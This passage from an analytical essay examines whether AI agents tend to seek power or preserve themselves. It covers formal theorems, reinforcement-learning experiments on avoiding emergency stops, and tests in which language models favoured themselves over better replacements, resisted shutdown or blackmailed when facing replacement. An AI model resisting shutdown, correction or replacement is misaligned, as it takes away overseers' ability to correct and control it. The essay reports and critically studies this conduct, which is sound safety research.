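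AIXI maximizes rewards that its designer or environment sets, not a randomly chosen utility for each history. The counts suggest what to expect if someone chooses an agent's goals blindly, but we can't tell from them what a particular AIXI will do.

### Agents that aren't optimal

Turner and Tadepalli extended the theorems to agents that don't find the best policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) covers any procedure whose choice depends on an adjustable parameter, such as a reward function. Roughly, a procedure is retargetable from A to B if, whenever a parameter setting leads it to choose A, a systematic change to that setting leads it to choose B. If there are more ways to retarget the procedure towards one set of outcomes than towards another, most settings will lead it to the first set.

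A procedure can meet this condition without being intelligent. In one of the paper's examples, the parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the procedure chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Swapping 1 with any other number turns a choice of A into a choice of B, so five of the six settings lead to B. A "stubborn" procedure that chooses A at every setting is not retargetable.

In his thesis, Turner (2022) concluded from these results that incentives to seek power arise under a wide range of decision-making procedures. He also suggested that an agent would very probably resist correction, because most possible goals conflict with ours. The theorems alone do not support this second claim, which also requires the agent's actual goal to resemble a random choice from the reward functions they cover. Turner has since cautioned against treating reward functions as the goals of trained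 systems.

Fixing the reward for death at 0 makes AIμ stubborn in this sense. AIμ chooses to live if all its rewards while alive are positive and chooses a fatal exit if they are all negative, and rearranging those rewards changes neither choice. To retarget it from one choice to the other, a designer has to change the rewards themselves, for instance by adding an offset.

### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

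Gallow tests the convergence thesis without Markov decision processes. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and randomly assigns how much she desires each way the world might turn out. When Sia has n acts to choose from, an act counts as a convergent means if she chooses it with probability greater than 1/n, the chance of picking it at random.

By this standard, Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards acts that will give her more choices later, but that she is no more likely than not to choose acts that promote her survival. The n-outcome example suggests how both findings can hold. When survival leads to a single outcome, living and dying are equally likely to be better. Living is more likely to be better only when an agent that survives can choose between outcomes. Gallow stresses that a bias towards having more choices later is not the same as a bias towards survival. For example,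 a robot locked in an empty room for the rest of its life survives but gains almost no choices.

Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, which could favour shutdown. Suppose Sia can either switch herself off or follow one of two plans for staying on. Switching off leads to one predictable world, while each plan leads by chance to one of ten different worlds. The desirabilities of all 21 worlds are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Averaging over ten worlds brings each plan's value close to 0.5, while the value of switching off can lie anywhere in the range. Switching off is best in about 45 per cent of cases, whereas a random choice among the three options would select it in 33 per cent.

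Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises the related objection that an agent with several goals may refuse to sacrifice the others for one of them. Showing that power would help with a goal therefore doesn't show that the agent will pursue power no matter what it must give up. Likewise, an agent may value survival without being willing to give up a given amount for it. The earlier thresholds measure that willingness.

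In an online discussion of his draft, Gallow said critics should direct their objections at his probability distribution over Sia's desires. He had chosen the most natural one he could think of, and he asked what should replace it.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, replies that no distribution is needed, because the incentive follows from the goal itself. If a goal requires the agent to keep operating for some time, the agent achieves less of it when shut down earlier. Clark concedes that this gives the direction of the incentive but not its size. The reply is correct for such goals, but it assumes Omohundro's premise that the agent itself must survive, so it doesn't cover the factory AI with a better successor. Clark also measures achievement upwards from zero, which corresponds to the non-negative rewards of Theorem 7. The reply therefore doesn't apply to a robot whose score falls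 with every minute it is late, because running for longer can only lower its score.

### Tarsney's case for a limited version

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the convergence thesis but argues that earlier theorems assume too much about the agent's goals and surroundings to establish a general claim. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, for example, need specific rules for how each region of their model universe changes and how resources produce more resources. Suppose an agent can spend two units in a region it doesn't care about and get five back. It gains three units to use in regions it does care about, so its indifference doesn't protect whatever was in the first region. This result is about resources, not survival. Tarsney reports that Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, finds no strong support in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's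 theorem or in Turner and colleagues' theorems for the conclusion that AI poses an existential risk.

Tarsney uses finite decision trees instead, with at least three possible final outcomes and any utility function over them. He assumes that the utility function comes from a distribution that satisfies three conditions:

- Swapping the utilities of any two outcomes doesn't change how likely the assignment is.
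- Every region of possible utility functions has a positive probability.
- The agent is almost certain not to be indifferent between all the outcomes.

An agent has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. In the simplest case, the stronger position offers every distribution the weaker one does and at least one more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is then more likely than not to choose the stronger position. If the stronger position also lets the agent shift probability a little in every direction from any distribution the weaker one offers, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it.

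He applies this to survival. A dead agent has no choices, so only one distribution over outcomes is available to it. If a living agent could produce the same distribution by doing nothing, it has that distribution available along with others. In the n-outcome example, the survivor can reach death's outcome as well as its own n outcomes. Living is then never worse than dying, and it is strictly better with probability n/(n + 1). If the agent breaks ties by tossing a coin, it chooses to live in 75 per cent of cases when n = 1, 87.5 per cent when n = 3, and 95.5 per cent when n = 10.

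Tarsney admits that the assumption that an agent can imitate death by staying idle is somewhat idealized. An idle machine still uses electricity, and its operators may react to its presence. The assumption fails altogether for an agent with negative rewards. If AIμ receives −0.7 at every step whatever it does, it can't get death's value of 0 by staying idle.

He also says that survival will typically satisfy the stronger condition, under which an agent is almost certain to choose it. That condition can hold only when the outcomes leave out the agent's own survival and describe the rest of the world, such as how many paperclips exist. If some outcomes include the agent being alive at the end, permanent death gives them a probability of exactly zero. Surviving can't make that probability any lower, so the condition fails.

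Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all such choices by power can predict even which option a random agent is more likely to take. Suppose there are ten outcomes, and one position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another position lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each.

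| Agent's goal | Ruling out one outcome | Boosting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nine good outcomes, one bad | 1 | 0.917 |
| One good outcome, nine bad | 0.111 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers to rule out the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please would rather make the one good outcome more likely. Without knowing how goals of each kind arise, nobody can say which choice is more likely. The same difficulty arises when a shutdown has side effects. If staying on gives an agent more control over some events but makes others impossible, the theorem doesn't determine what most agents would choose.

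The prediction is firmer when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Every expected-utility maximizer values such power at least as much as almost anything else it could have. Tarsney thinks convergence may be of little use for predicting behaviour in a world with many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out some desirable futures.

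An agent that wants power in this sense also may not need to take it from anyone. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza in which everyone would accept any topping that any member suggested, so each member has absolute power over the order. Power leads to conflict when the parties want different things and won't defer to each other, as when an operator intends to shut down an agent that prefers to stay on.

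### Empowerment and Self-AIXI

Power-seeking might also come from the way an agent learns. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) claims this about Self-AIXI, the version of AIXI that predicts its own actions. Empowerment measures how much an agent's next few actions determine what happens afterwards. In a deterministic world, an agent that can choose among eight distinguishable results has three bits of empowerment. An agent whose actions have no effect, as in a death state, has zero.

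Self-AIXI learns a probability distribution ζ over its own actions, which should come to match the optimal policy π*. Hayashi and Takahashi use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions that is zero when they agree, and derive the following relation:

variational empowerment = empowerment − (total mismatch between π* and ζ)

They argue that as Self-AIXI learns, the mismatch shrinks to zero, so variational empowerment reaches its maximum. They conclude that universal agents seek power for its own sake, as part of a drive to reduce uncertainty and keep options open, as well as for the reward it helps them get.

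The equation doesn't support that conclusion. Reducing the mismatch brings variational empowerment closer to the agent's actual empowerment, but doesn't increase actual empowerment. Suppose Self-AIXI is in a small room where its empowerment is one bit and the mismatch is half a bit. When it learns to predict itself perfectly, its variational empowerment rises from 0.5 bits to 1. Moving to a place where it had three bits of empowerment would raise this further, but learning to predict itself gives the agent no reason to move. The equation also holds in a death state, where empowerment is zero and the mismatch is zero once ζ matches π*.

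The claim that the mismatch disappears also needs more support. Hayashi and Takahashi rely on an earlier result that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's, but two policies can earn the same reward while choosing different actions. If going left and going right are equally good, π* might always go left while ζ predicts right, in which case the mismatch would never disappear.

A further problem is that one term in their formula for choosing actions steers the agent away from the optimal policy π*, although Hayashi and Takahashi intend the term to bring ζ closer to π*. The formula subtracts λ × ln(π*/ζ) from each action's value, where the constant λ sets the term's weight. Suppose two actions have equal value, π* gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and ζ gives each 0.5. With λ = 1, the formula subtracts about 0.59 from the value of the action that is more likely under π* and adds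 about 1.61 to the value of the other. When λ = 0, which they identify with the original Self-AIXI, the term disappears from the agent's objective.

Hayashi and Takahashi don't model death or shutdown. An agent that actually received a bonus for empowerment would have some reason to survive, because death would end the bonus. If each bit of empowerment added 0.1 per step, three bits would add 0.3 to the agent's reward at each step. An agent that otherwise earned −0.2 per step would then prefer to live, but one that earned −0.7 would still prefer to die. Hayashi and Takahashi also claim that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's in the long run, and they suggest adjusting any empowerment term so that reward eventually outweighs it. With that adjustment, the agent's rewards would eventually determine whether it preferred to live or die.

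## Experiments with trained systems

Nobody can run AIμ or AIXI, but ordinary reinforcement learning has a close counterpart to Theorems 7 and 8. Many training tasks are divided into episodes that end when, for example, a simulated robot falls over or reaches its goal. Standard algorithms count no reward after that point, so ending an episode has a value of 0, as death does for AIμ. If Martin and colleagues' prediction carries over, agents should prolong episodes when rewards are positive and cut them short when rewards are negative, whatever their designers wanted.

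Unlike AIXI, a simulated robot starts again after every fall, so it can learn from thousands of its own "deaths". These experiments therefore test how an agent behaves once it knows its risks, as AIμ does, but not whether a learner with only one life would discover those risks in time.

### Agents that stall and agents that quit

The early evidence comes from adversarial imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy an expert without telling it the expert's goal. A second program, the discriminator, looks at each move and estimates the probability D that the expert made it. The higher D is, the more reward the agent gets. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, compared three formulas that researchers were using to turn D into a reward:

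| D | −ln(1 − D) | ln D | ln D − ln(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three rewards rise with D, but they can teach different behaviour. Regardless of how well the agent imitates the expert, −ln(1 − D) gives it a positive reward at every step, while ln D gives it a negative one.

Suppose the expert goes from a start state to a middle state and then to the goal, where the episode ends. An agent could instead step back from the middle to the start once before finishing. It earns nothing for stepping back, because the expert never does that, but it then collects the reward for the opening move a second time. With −ln(1 − D), γ = 0.99 and a fully trained discriminator, the opening move pays 0.693 and the final move 1.099 (the paper prints base-10 logarithms, which doesn't affect the comparison):

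return of the expert's route = 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 ≈ 1.78

return with one detour = 0.693 + 0 + 0.980 × 0.693 + 0.970 × 1.099 ≈ 2.44

The detour earns more reward, and going back and forth forever would earn about 35 if the discriminator stayed the same. Kostrikov and colleagues saw this kind of failure with a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible. Even with 600 human demonstrations, an agent trained with the reward −ln(1 − D) completely failed to reproduce the humans' behavior.

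The same bias looks like skill on a task where staying alive is part of the goal. In the hopper task, a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward without falling. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 0.5 for every move, so the agent received a reward of 0.69 at every step and learned nothing about the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat an agent trained to copy the expert's moves directly. This comes close to testing the reward offset by itself, because when every reward is the same positive constant, a policy's value is that constant multiplied by its discounted lifetime, and the agent can increase it only by staying up longer.

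The reward ln D − ln(1 − D) produced the opposite bias. This reward can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so D is low and most rewards are negative. Agents then commonly learned to end their episodes early to avoid further penalties, instead of learning to imitate the expert.

To fix this, Kostrikov and colleagues added an explicit state for the end of the episode and let the discriminator learn its reward as well, so the death value is no longer fixed at 0. Being finished then earns a high reward if the expert finishes quickly and a low one if the expert keeps going. Agents with this change quickly learned the robot-arm tasks.

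In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built a simpler test of the same bias. The agent can move between two states for up to ten steps, or leave for a state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so the best policy is to stay in the first and leave in the second. They trained each algorithm 15 times, with demonstrations from an optimal expert. Two implementations of GAIL, a popular imitation method, learned to stay in both versions, and another learned to leave in both. Each matched the expert in one version and did worse than a random policy in the other.

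Freire and colleagues also tested an algorithm that learns rewards from comparisons between pairs of behaviour segments. The segments were all the same length, which in this task meant they had the same total reward, so comparing them gave the algorithm no information about the reward. It kept the random reward function it had started with. Some runs matched the expert and others did no better than chance, depending on that function's random starting values.

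Designers who work with simulated bodies have long known that agents may learn to end their episodes early. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows that when a pendulum controller accumulates negative rewards and can end its episode early, doing so becomes a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. The paper lists two standard fixes: a bonus for each step the agent stays alive, which is a positive reward offset, and a penalty for ending the episode, which lowers the value of death. If an agent receives a reward of −0.2 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, a bonus above 0.2 per step or a single penalty above 20 would keep it going.

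### An emergency stop with no penalty

In most of these tasks, the agent's own movements end the episode. A more recent experiment is closer to shutdown because a supervisor ends the episode. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft while a simulated supervisor triggered an emergency stop whenever something went wrong. The agents started from a policy that imitated an expert, and further training rewarded them for staying close to that policy.

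In one experiment, the agent learned to avoid being stopped even though being stopped carried no penalty, and its rate of successful landings fell sharply. Without a penalty, it should have had no reason to change its original policy.

The cause was how the algorithm recorded a stop. It treated the stop as the end of the episode, after which the agent could earn nothing, including the reward for resembling its original policy. Pronovost and colleagues therefore recommend treating a stop as an interruption. If e is 1 when the supervisor stops the agent and 0 otherwise, and V is the estimated value of the next state, the value that a stopped move teaches the agent is:

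if a stop ends everything: −e

if a stop is an interruption: −e + γ × V

Suppose the next state is worth 20 and γ = 0.99. Without the penalty e, the agent loses 19.8 points under the first rule when it is stopped. It loses nothing under the second rule, because it learns as if the episode had continued. Normalization has a similar effect on a universal agent, because the agent then plans as if percepts could not stop.

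The experiment supports the theory's prediction that an agent can learn to avoid being stopped, but it did not test the prediction that an agent should learn to get itself stopped if staying alive brings negative rewards. The lander could avoid situations in which its supervisor tended to stop it but had no way to interfere with the supervisor, so the result does not show an agent resisting shutdown.

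Pronovost and colleagues found that agents trained with the interruption rule and a penalty of 1 for each stop could tolerate many mistaken stops. Even when random stops were frequent enough to interrupt about 90 per cent of otherwise successful training flights, the agents later landed 91 per cent of the time without a supervisor. An agent can therefore learn from being switched off which behaviour people object to, without also learning that being off means losing its future.

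### Survival under the wrong rewards

Some agents stay alive even when their rewards don't encourage it. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents for *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using five algorithms that learn only from recorded behaviour. For many of the agents, they replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1.

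On several sets of hopper recordings, agents trained on the wrong rewards stayed upright longer than the agents in the recordings. A few scored higher than agents trained on the true rewards.

By Theorem 8, a hopper that gets negative rewards for moving well should prefer to fall if it values a fall at 0. The results with reversed rewards differ because the algorithms are pessimistic. They assign low values to whatever the recordings don't cover, and the recordings stop when the hopper falls. For the runs with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues also removed the final steps that marked a fall as the end of an episode. The data therefore didn't show that a fallen hopper would stop losing points, and the algorithms assigned a low value to what came after a fall. This is close to the worst-case reading that Wyeth and Hutter studied, in which an agent avoids death even if all its rewards are negative.

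Pessimism only keeps an agent near the recorded behaviour, so the agent does well only if staying near that behaviour leads to good results. In a small grid world with a key to reach and lava to avoid, the recordings stopped early whenever the agent touched lava and could continue indefinitely once it reached the key. A pessimistic agent reached the key under all three kinds of wrong reward. In many of the hopper recordings, the longest runs were also the best. In a task with a simulated running animal, by contrast, every recording lasted 1,000 steps, and agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than simple imitation.

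Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct, but the agents are trying to stay close to their training data. If that data showed robots that always powered down on request and then sat safely in a dock, an agent trained with the same pessimism could learn to power down on request. An observer who saw only that an agent avoided ending its episode could not tell whether it expected positive rewards, valued death at the lowest possible reward, or was staying close to its training data. That ambiguity is harder to resolve in language models, whose training data consists largely of human writing.

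### Language models asked about their own replacement

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tested 23 models without asking them directly whether they wanted to survive, because safety training can teach a model to deny this. A program generated 1,000 scenarios in which a company considers replacing one AI system with another. Each scenario gives both systems' scores on three to five standard tests, and the new system's average score is up to 5 percentage points higher.

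Every model judged each scenario twice, once with a prompt describing it as the system in use and once with a prompt describing it as the proposed replacement. The scores were the same both times, so a consistent judge would make the same recommendation. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model recommended itself both times.

Thirteen of the 23 models had a rate above 40 per cent. A model that answered by tossing a coin would score 25 per cent, but it would also argue against itself 25 per cent of the time, and most models hardly ever did that. The full results for five of them show the difference:

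| Model | Favours itself in both roles | Favours the other system in both roles | Upgrades in both roles | Keeps the old system in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 77.0% | 0.0% | 22.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 76.6% | 0.1% | 22.5% | 0.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 54.8% | 0.9% | 41.4% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 33.2% | 1.0% | 63.3% | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.7% | 23.7% | 66.3% | 6.3% |

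Migliarini and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest self-preservation rate of the models tested, but it was inconsistent in more than a quarter of scenarios, mostly because it favoured the other system. In another test, which used real model names and published scores, it often agreed to be replaced by models with weaker results. A low rate can therefore come from deference as well as from careful judgement.

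To find out which role distorted the models' answers, Migliarini and colleagues had six open models judge some scenarios as outsiders. Qwen3-30B Instruct agreed with its own neutral verdict about 86 per cent of the time when it played the replacement, but only about 32 per cent when it played the system in use. In the latter role, it often defended itself by citing integration costs or proven reliability, which the prompt had never mentioned.

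Migliarini and colleagues present the benchmark as a test of instrumental convergence, but the convergence argument doesn't clearly predict these answers. A model whose goal is to serve the company should accept replacement when a better system is ready, just as the factory AI accepted a more productive successor. Resistance makes sense for an agent that, like AIμ, can collect reward only while it runs, for one with an intrinsic survival goal, or for a system that is playing a part. The prompts assign the model an identity, and some require it to speak in the first person or as the system they describe. A human actor given the same script might well argue for keeping the old system without caring what happened to it.

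Changing the prompt doesn't establish whether the models are trying to preserve themselves. Calling the new system a fine-tuned version of the old one lowered the rate for Qwen3-30B Instruct from 76.6 to 67.9 per cent, while mentioning a competitor raised it to 81.4 per cent. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that the models resist a break in identity. But a fine-tuned version of a familiar system is also easier to install, so an employee with no stake in the outcome might be more willing to switch to it too. When the prompt told the model to accept replacement, the rate fell to 32.1 per cent.

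More reasoning usually reduced the bias. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate fell from 69.8 per cent with little reasoning to 37.9 per cent with a lot. If the bias came from models working out that they must exist to reach their goals, more reasoning should strengthen it. The decline fits better with a habit that deliberation can correct, although the models might also have realized that they were being tested. Migliarini and colleagues checked this by suppressing the internal signal associated with test awareness in two models. The rate did not rise in either, which counts against the idea that this awareness was hiding a stronger bias.

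Models in use defended themselves most when the new system scored only slightly higher, and many gave way as the gap between the scores grew. The gap is somewhat like the quantity that the earlier calculations used to measure how much an agent would give up to stay on. But here the company gives up the better performance, and nobody knows how much the model values that performance. The result therefore doesn't show what value, if any, the model gives to being off.

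### Tests in which models could act

A model's recommendation that a company keep it has no consequences in these tests. Other researchers have put models in simulated situations where they could interfere with their own shutdown or replacement. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews tests of this kind by Palisade Research, Anthropic and Apollo Research. Models from several companies interfered in some runs, at rates that varied widely between models and between wordings of the instructions.

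Migliarini and colleagues cite both sides of a dispute over the best-known of these tests. Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade reported in 2025 that some models resisted shutdown while working on a task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda replied that the models may have been trying to follow conflicting instructions, since they were given a task and also told about a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing it. A model that prioritized the task would then appear to be protecting itself.

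According to Chin, resistance fell when Palisade stated more clearly that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else, but it did not disappear in every model. This supports the idea that ambiguous instructions explain much of the behaviour. The remaining cases are harder to interpret, because a model can give a clear instruction too little weight without valuing its own survival. Palisade has suggested that rewarding correct final answers in training might teach a model to treat any interruption as an obstacle.

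Chin also reports that models resisted more when they were told in the prompt that they would never run again. This matches the theory of universal agents, in which only a permanent end counts as death, not a pause. But the same distinction appears in human stories, where characters fight death and don't mind falling asleep.

Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, argues that current models are more likely to be imitating training text full of people who want to live than deriving a need to survive from their goals. Mao offers this mainly as an argument, though one result Chin describes is consistent with it. After Anthropic trained Claude on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI, the model blackmailed much less often in a test where it faced replacement. Such stories can change a model's goals as well as what it imitates, so the result doesn't show which explanation is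 correct.

Mao also fine-tuned a model on 500 synthetic texts written to express calm acceptance of an ending, and all five measures of its wording shifted in the intended direction. This shows that training text can change how a model writes about its own end. Mao acknowledges that a model could write this way and still act to keep itself running.

A better test would vary how much a shutdown would set back the model's goal. Researchers could compare a model whose task is unfinished with one that has just completed it, or tell the model that a successor will complete the task equally well. An agent with only instrumental reasons to survive should stop resisting when shutdown would not set back its goal, while a model that imitates characters afraid of death might resist in every case. Even this test would not show the effect of the reward range. Kostrikov and colleagues could see the reward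 their agents received at every step and compare reward formulas with opposite signs. The language-model tests involve no such reward while the model is running, so experimenters cannot lower it from positive to negative and see whether the model starts trying to be switched off.
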